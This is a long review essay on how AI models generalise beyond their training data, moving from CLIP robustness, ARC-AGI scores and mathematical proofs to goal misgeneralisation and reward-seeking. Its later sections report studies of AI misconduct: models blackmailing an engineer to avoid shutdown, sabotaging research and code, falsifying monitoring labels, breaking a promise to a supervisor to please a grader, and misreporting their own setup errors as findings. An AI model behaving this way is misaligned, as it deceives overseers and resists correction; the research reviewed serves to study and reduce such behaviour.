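CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, so its success could have come from the captions, the contrastive loss, the amount of data or the kind of data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tests these explanations. It measures effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict. Changing the size of the training set while keeping its distribution the same did not affect effective robustness, though more data raised ordinary accuracy. The researchers also recovered the original captions of about 460,000 ImageNet photographs and trained a CLIP model on them, but it was no more robust than an ordinary classifier. They concluded that the main cause was the more diverse training distribution, and that language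 and the contrastive loss contributed little or nothing.

More diverse training data does not always make a model more robust. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) compares CLIP models trained on six public collections of captioned images. No collection was best for every shift, and training on a mixture often gave less robustness than training on the best collection alone. A developer who knows which shift to expect may therefore do better with the collection that suits it than with all of them.

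*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether CLIP does well on unfamiliar images because its web training data contained near-copies of them. The researchers removed every training image that was more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's images were, then trained new models on the rest. These models did not perform significantly worse, and they were still far more robust than ImageNet-trained networks with similar ordinary accuracy.

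This rules out near-copies, but the training data still contains thousands of other sketches. In 2024 Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed all drawings and paintings from the web collection LAION, leaving about 57 million natural photographs, and trained CLIP models on those. These models did much worse on renditions than models whose training data included some. The researchers concluded that a significant part of CLIP's ability to recognise unfamiliar renditions comes from training on others in the same style.

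Rare concepts show the same dependence. Also in 2024, Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues counted how often thousands of concepts occurred in five image-text collections and compared the counts with the accuracy of 34 models. Accuracy on a concept rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in its frequency. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds ten percentage points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about ten more. This is the exponential need for data that Goyal and Bengio suspected, at least for image-text models and rare concepts.

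### When nobody knows the training data

Researchers could settle these questions by retraining CLIP on public collections with chosen examples removed. They can rarely do this with leading language models, whose developers disclose little about the training data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, add that such a model has several training distributions. Developers first train it to predict text, then to follow instructions, and then on people's preferences or other feedback. A programming request in an unusual format can resemble data from the first stage but not the second. If the model fails, it may have the knowledge but not recognise what the user wants.

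Even with full access to the training text, it would be hard to decide which test questions are new to a model. An exact search for the questions misses paraphrases and translations. In 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion parameters on reworded test questions. It matched the much larger GPT-4 on those tests, and the standard search for overlapping strings didn't detect the reworded questions. A high score on an old public test is therefore weak evidence of generalisation, even when a search finds no overlap.

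Researchers test models on unfamiliar inputs by altering known problems, writing new ones, inventing rules or training small models whose data they control, though each method involves a trade-off.

Researchers can easily make unfamiliar test inputs by altering known problems. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple took grade-school arithmetic problems and added a remark that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis. Accuracy fell by more than 65% for the weakest model and by 17.5% for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The altered problems are trickier as well as less familiar, so without people's scores on them it is hard to tell how much of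 the drop is due to unfamiliarity.

Ciphers allow a cleaner comparison because the familiarity of the answer can change while the rule stays the same. In 2023 Tom McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted along the alphabet. It decoded 51% correctly when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A program that applied the rule would do equally well on both. In 2024 they repeated the test with o1-preview. Reasoning helped a great deal, particularly on rare versions of common tasks, but accuracy still ranged from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely.

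Testing models on newly written problems rules out memorised answers. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI commissioned about a thousand arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular public test. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop.

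Competitions supply harder problems on a fixed date. When Ivo Petrov and colleagues graded models' proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad shortly after the contest, one model scored about 25% and all the others less than 5%. Four months later, unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Reported failures on new problems can evidently become outdated within months. But newly written problems may still be of a familiar kind, since olympiad problems call for techniques that appear in many published solutions.

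### Does step-by-step reasoning survive a shift?

Researchers can be certain how a model behaves outside its training distribution only if they train it from scratch on known data. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) does this for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The researchers trained small language models to transform strings of letters, for example by replacing each letter with one further along the alphabet or by moving all the letters along one place. In one test, the training data contained three of the four ways of applying two such operations in sequence. The model was always right on those three, but only about 0.01% of its answers on the fourth were right. The researchers also varied the length of the strings and the format of the question, and concluded that such reasoning is "a brittle mirage" beyond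 the training distribution.

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, replied in a blog post that the models were far too small and the task too mechanical to support such a broad conclusion. Reasoning in ordinary language lets a large model correct a mistake and try another approach, while the toy task has only one correct sequence of steps. This objection has some force, but it doesn't explain why the small models failed.

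The experiments of Pruthi and colleagues suggest that the failure reflects a lack of variety in the training data more than a general limit of step-by-step reasoning. Their step-by-step models trained on a far greater variety of cipher sequences and handled unseen sequences almost perfectly. A network with only three combinations to learn can easily memorise them as three separate tasks. The web offers more variety than either experiment, though nobody controls which combinations it contains.

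In June 2025 another Apple study, by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, started a similar dispute about large models. The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles whose difficulty they could raise without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Three discs take seven moves and ten take 1,023. The models did well on small stacks, but their accuracy fell to zero on larger ones, even when the prompt included the correct algorithm.

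Alex Lawsen, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied that the scoring had confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long list of moves. Listing all the moves for a large stack can exceed a model's output limit, and the models' answers sometimes included a note that the list was being cut short. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one. He also noticed that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the study had marked models wrong for failing to solve them. The output limit can't explain all the failures, because some models made mistakes well before reaching it. But a model that can write the program has generalised to any number of discs, which scoring a list of moves doesn't measure.

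### Puzzles with unknown rules

ARC-AGI, a series of tests devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, relies on invented rules. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces these puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. A player has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The organisers keep the test puzzles private.

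When the ARC-AGI-3 games were new, the best models could barely play them. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By November, the leading models had almost mastered the games, at least under favourable conditions. The table combines percentage scores from ARC Prize's leaderboard and from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). For OpenAI's models, the leaderboard lists one ARC-AGI-2 score for the whole family.

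| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, developer's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8 | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3 | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8 | 81.2 | 97.7 |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write between moves. The developer's setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses long histories to fit its context window. A low score can therefore come from forgetting rather than poor generalisation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two changes tripled the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, with no further training.

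The models also compare well with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisers tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions that successful players needed for each level. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. The number of actions matters because a program could solve many games by trying everything, but would need far more actions than a person. The organisers had expected such efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

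It is unclear whether these scores show generalisation to something new, because the individual puzzles are new but of a kind that is now familiar. Language models receive ARC grids as numbers that stand for colours. In its analysis of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize (2025) noted that Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour for each number, although nobody had told it the code. The model had evidently learned from ARC material. Developers can also generate unlimited practice puzzles, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores came from practice on similar games.

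ARC-AGI's switch from grids to games is a natural experiment in generalisation. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the grids of ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.78% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Even if a better memory would have tripled the second score, being very good at unfamiliar grids had clearly not made the model good at unfamiliar games. The weaker models on the November leaderboard show the same gap. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the grids and 2.55% on the games. The best test of a model's generalisation may therefore be its score in the first weeks of a new format, before anyone has had time to practise. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, which is supposed to require new ideas.

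Very large models are no longer necessary for good results. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an openly available model and run offline on limited hardware. It scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, the system tests hypotheses about the rules in short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs. Its parameters don't change during the test games. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. So broad pretraining isn't the only way to solve such puzzles, although the best systems all use it.

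ARC Prize itself doesn't regard these results as proof of general intelligence. Its games have fixed rules and clear goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. They don't test changes like a move to a hospital that defines sepsis differently or rarely measures urea.

### Proofs of open problems

Mathematical research gives stronger evidence against memorisation, because a proof that doesn't exist yet can't have been in the training data. In 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. It states that any network of points and lines that can't be split further by cutting a single line has a set of closed loops that together use every line exactly twice. OpenAI also produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of a fluid under an outside force. The mathematician Levent Alpöge,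 working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

Experts had worked on these problems for decades without success, so the 2026 language models could not have produced the proofs just by repeating or lightly rearranging solutions from their training data. The proofs also show that the models' step-by-step reasoning does not always break down when a problem differs from those in training.

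It is less clear what the proofs imply about other kinds of shift. A new proof uses the same rules of logic and the same definitions as earlier ones, but it combines the permitted steps in a new and very long sequence, which makes it an extreme case of systematic generalisation. It doesn't involve concept shift, where the right answer to the same question changes, or a spurious feature whose correlation with the answer suddenly reverses. A model could therefore be excellent at mathematics and still classify chest X-rays by a metal marker in the image rather than by the lungs.

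Mathematics also has reliable checking. If a system finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a thousand, and the attempts are independent, then 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one success, which a proof checker can pick out. A doctor given 3,000 diagnoses, nearly all of them wrong, would have no comparable way to find the right one. Developers can also use these checks in training, by rewarding a model for correct answers, so models get far more practice in mathematics than in fields where results can't be graded automatically. The proofs are still impressive, since blind search would never reach the Riemann hypothesis, but the success rate with checking may be a poor guide to the success rate without it.

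Research without automatic checks has gone less well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on tasks from its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, the leading models met 65% of the requirements for an employee's work. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models instead of an error in its own setup.

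*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Yet some of the same model families produced the proofs. The difference may arise because success on an open problem is precisely defined, while a researcher at Epoch first has to decide which question is worth asking.

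This is only indirect evidence about OOD generalisation. Epoch's tasks are difficult partly because they are vague, long and dependent on the group's own standards, not necessarily because they are unlike anything in the training data. People also reuse ideas most of the time. Separating the effects of novelty from those of vagueness would require open-ended tasks of equal difficulty, some in well-studied areas and some in new ones.

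### Reasoning models and Bengio's prediction

Results on the first version of ARC-AGI support Bengio's claim that scaling would not be enough without the deliberate thinking he called System 2. Years of scaling without deliberation raised scores only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Later that year OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason at length before answering, reached 87.5% using a very large amount of computation. It had also trained on some of the public puzzles, so the comparison with the earlier models isn't perfectly fair.

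Bengio expected that networks would need built-in structure, such as modules and a small shared workspace, to deliberate. This prediction was wrong, or at least has not yet been confirmed. The successful models use general architectures and learned to deliberate through training, mostly on problems with checkable answers.

A defender of Bengio could reply that the structure is still there, in the text. A written chain of reasoning moves forward one step at a time, each step usually involves only a few named things, and every later step can refer back to it, which is a fair description of his workspace. GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games are even closer to what he had in mind. According to ARC Prize, the model recorded objects, positions and rules in its own compact, algebra-like shorthand and used them to plan. In the standard setup, these notes were all it could carry from one part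 of a game to the next, so the model must have relied on them.

The analogy is limited because a transformer can attend to everything in its context at once, whereas Bengio wanted a narrow bottleneck. Extra reasoning before each move also added almost nothing once the model could keep its history. In the developer's setup, which allowed this, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the games with its reasoning switched off and at least 98% at every other level. In the standard setup, it scored 35.2% with no reasoning, 17.5% with a little and 62.7% with the maximum.

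Bengio's riskiest prediction was that scaling alone would leave a substantial gap between ordinary networks and people. The gap has closed on unfamiliar games with clear goals but not on Epoch's open-ended research tasks, although the models are improving fast enough that it may close there too. The prediction also covered learning efficiency, which these tests don't measure. A person comes to an ARC game with a few decades of experience, while a leading model has trained on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes. Even if a model matches people after that much training, structure might still help it learn from less data.

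### Can agents escape the limits of a fixed model?

All these models learned from data with a cutoff date, and even a perfect learner can't know what happened afterwards. Wang and colleagues argued in May 2026 that this calls for a different approach to OOD generalisation. Invariant training, data augmentation and adaptation to new inputs all adjust the model to handle a shift. An agent can instead look up a document, run a program, divide the problem into parts, ask a person or decline to answer.

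Their central idea is a "parameter coverage ceiling". Take all the parameter settings that developers could reach by any practical adjustment of a model. An input is below the ceiling if at least one of these settings gives an expected error within some tolerance ε. Wang and colleagues identify two kinds of input above it:

- The answer depends on information that is neither in the model nor in the data available for adjusting it, such as yesterday's news or a private document.
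- The answer requires more exact computation than any reachable setting can provide, such as multiplying very long numbers.

An agent can use external resources as well as the model, so it can handle every input the model can and possibly more. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is tautological. The argument doesn't establish how much the resources add, which is the interesting question.

The ceiling is also not fixed, because it depends on which adjustments count as practical, and the definition deliberately leaves this open. Retraining on this morning's newspapers also adjusts the parameters, and would bring yesterday's news below the ceiling. The first limit is therefore on the supply of information, not on what parameters can hold. For the second limit, Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which networks failed at exact calculation, and theoretical results that support the same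 conclusion, but they only sketch an argument.

They expect the objection that larger models will solve the problem anyway, and accept that scaling improves many kinds of OOD behaviour, but argue that it can't supply a fact from after training. This is correct, though looking up such a fact isn't generalisation in the usual sense. The agent turns an unfamiliar question into the familiar task of reading a document and reporting what it contains, which is enough for a user who only wants the right answer.

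This could be very useful for the failures recorded in hospitals. An agent that applied a sepsis model at a new site might look up how the hospital defines sepsis, find that urea results were missing and request the test, or check the local frequency of the disease before choosing an alarm threshold. An invariant predictor can do none of this. But the agent would have to detect that something was different, and the jointly trained pneumonia network gave no sign that it was relying on cues about the hospital instead of the lungs. Wang and colleagues emphasise that such failures often give no warning. Their agents must diagnose the shift before choosing a response, and the model making the diagnosis may itself be unreliable on the unfamiliar data.

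Wang and colleagues' evidence that agents work comes from existing systems that search for documents, use tools or check their own answers. But they define a true agent as one that diagnoses the shift, chooses between strategies, can use outside resources, and checks its answer and tries again if necessary. Its strategies must also include updating its own parameters. Frieder's system does most of this on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but its parameters stay fixed while it plays, so it wouldn't qualify. Wang and colleagues admit that many well-known systems meet only part of the definition. The results for these partial systems are encouraging, but they also suggest that a system can succeed without meeting the full definition.

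Access to feedback doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn from it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a July test in which models repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, and could learn from their earlier attempts, but Epoch AI found little evidence that they did. ARC-AGI-3 scores from later in the year show that newer models can work out a game's rules as they play, but those games are much simpler. When GPT-6 Astra misread its own failed runs as a discovery, it already had the tools and data it needed to find the mistake.

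## How trained goals and conduct carry over to new situations

Puzzles, proofs and research tasks test whether a model can still do something when its inputs are unfamiliar, but they reveal little about what it will use its abilities for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail after a distribution shift. If its capabilities fail to generalise, it stops doing anything sensible. In goal misgeneralisation, it still acts skilfully but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. They consider this more dangerous, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one can use its skills to cause arbitrarily bad outcomes. Bengio's Scientist AI, a predictor without goals of its own, is one attempt to avoid the problem.

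### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by trial and error, making it more likely to repeat actions that led to high reward. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on many different levels, but always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent became good at reaching the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

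"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward couldn't determine which one the agent learned. In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. As with the blue triangle, the training data didn't show whether colour or shape mattered, so the outcome depended on the network's inductive bias.

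Success rates can hide this kind of failure, because an agent that runs through a level often touches the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that was also trained with the coin at the end of the level. When the coin was moved, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent.

It is also hard to say exactly what such an agent is pursuing. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test whether their agent was heading for it. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. But the network's "critic", the part that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest scores to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. Two parts of the same network had therefore learned different wrong goals. An agent's "goal" in these experiments is a summary of its behaviour, which may not match any single thing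 stored in the network.

Moving the coin in training largely solved the problem. Putting it in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level. So the training data didn't have to cover every position, as long as the coin was sometimes away from the wall. The original levels had varied enough to teach the agent to avoid obstacles, but the coin was always at the wall.

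A little variation in training isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also change a language model's conduct in situations far from those it covered. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with code that had security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, or in conflict with human interests or values. Some said that AI should enslave humans. The original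 GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. It almost disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, even though the code was the same. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly supply bad code, as well as how to write it. The variety of examples also mattered, since models trained repeatedly on 500 different examples became less misaligned than models trained for equally long on 6,000.

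Other kinds of bad data can have the same effect. In June 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. That same month, researchers at OpenAI found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore its good behaviour.

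These experiments show that narrow training can have broad effects, but the rates they found don't transfer to ordinary products. Nearly every example in the training sets was harmful, which would be unusual in practice. The main tests also measured what the models wrote in answer to a question, not what they did with real tools and a task to finish.

### Training on cases and training on reasons

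Developers would like good conduct to spread as easily. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The researchers think this was mainly because its safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, without the tools an agent uses. In unfamiliar situations it fell back on what it had learned from internet text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In line with this, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

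The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well. The table compares this with training on other data. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
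| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data resembled the tests least, because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only discussed it. They worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas resembling the tests, despite containing about a twenty-eighth as much text. They also gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations very different from the tests.

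Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better can work better than only showing it the right actions. Their evidence supports this, although the effect of the reasons is hard to separate from the effect of the answers' general quality. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so asking for advice instead of action was not enough by itself.

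Less direct training also helped. In another Anthropic experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations produced a small improvement, even though the model never needed the tools. OpenAI has also reported evidence that training a model to show traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations about health, law and other subjects can improve its behaviour more broadly.

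Kutasov and colleagues tested many versions of their training data on the same dilemmas, which is one reason for caution. None of the advice examples resembled the tests, but the test results still influenced which data they developed further. DomainBed had a similar problem when researchers used the test domain to choose a model's settings. The broader assessment provides some protection, but Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that it too covers a limited set of failures. They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating.

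In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI. Such cases show that misconduct persists, but they do not measure how common it is.

### Variety can favour seeking reward

Moving the coin worked because it made "go right" a less successful strategy than "get the coin". This remedy may fail if the model learns to pursue the reward itself. During RL, a grader, usually automated, scores the model's outputs. A model might learn to work out what the grader will score highly and produce that, whether or not its developers or users want it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. Adding more environments can't separate a high score from the reward, because the score determines the reward.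 A model that correctly predicts what the grader will score highly can do well in every environment.

More varied training might even make reward-seeking more likely. A formula in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) helps to explain why. It describes a common form of RL that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. With each batch of training, the weight of a behaviour grows, on a logarithmic scale, by

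c · π · A

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, A is how much better than average those attempts score, and c is a constant that depends on the training method. A behaviour can therefore spread because it is already common or because it earns a lot of reward.

Suppose a narrow trick appears in 10% of attempts but works in only one environment, while a general strategy appears in 2% of attempts and works everywhere. Both have the same advantage A. After 1,000 batches in a single environment, the trick has received five times as much reinforcement as the general strategy. If the same 1,000 batches are instead divided equally among 100 environments, each with its own trick, each trick is reinforced in only 10 batches. The general strategy is still reinforced in all 1,000, so it receives 20 times as much reinforcement as any one trick. This calculation ignores changes in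 π during training and assumes that reinforcing the general strategy in one environment strengthens it equally in the others.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a fuller mathematical account of why some traits spread during RL. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is diverse enough.

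Training in varied environments favours general strategies over narrow tricks, but it doesn't settle which general strategy a model learns. Seeking reward works across environments, and so does trying to do what the user wants. Which one prevails depends partly on which is more common at the start and partly on the graders. If a grader sometimes rewards work that only looks correct, reward-seeking has an advantage over honest effort. Variety can therefore spread an unwanted strategy as well as a useful skill, and the quality of the rewards matters as much as the range of tasks.

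### Measuring reward-seeking

A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy uses the style it believes its grader rewards, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'. Stating the users' preference was important because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing.

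The researchers applied this method to several stages of an RL run, without safety training, that OpenAI had used to make its o3 model more capable. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model often sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, and on average it did so more strongly later in the run. Its preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading documents which said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading documents which said that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had broken the promise in about 87% of cases before it read any documents, so the documents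 didn't teach it to be dishonest. The 9% is more worrying, because it suggests that the model's honesty depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study, reports a similar pattern in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

The method also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies were already known. For a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. However, the o3 results come from one run and from tasks that the researchers built to create a conflict. The run left out safety training, so its results can't show how often the released o3 would behave this way. The researchers also didn't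 vary the range of training environments while keeping everything else the same, so the increase over the run doesn't directly test the prediction about variety.

The effect may not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Olmo's developers may have used less RL or different tasks, but the two models differ in too many ways for a comparison to identify the reason. A better test would be to train copies of one model with the same amount of RL on narrower and wider sets of tasks, then measure how far each copy sides with the grader.
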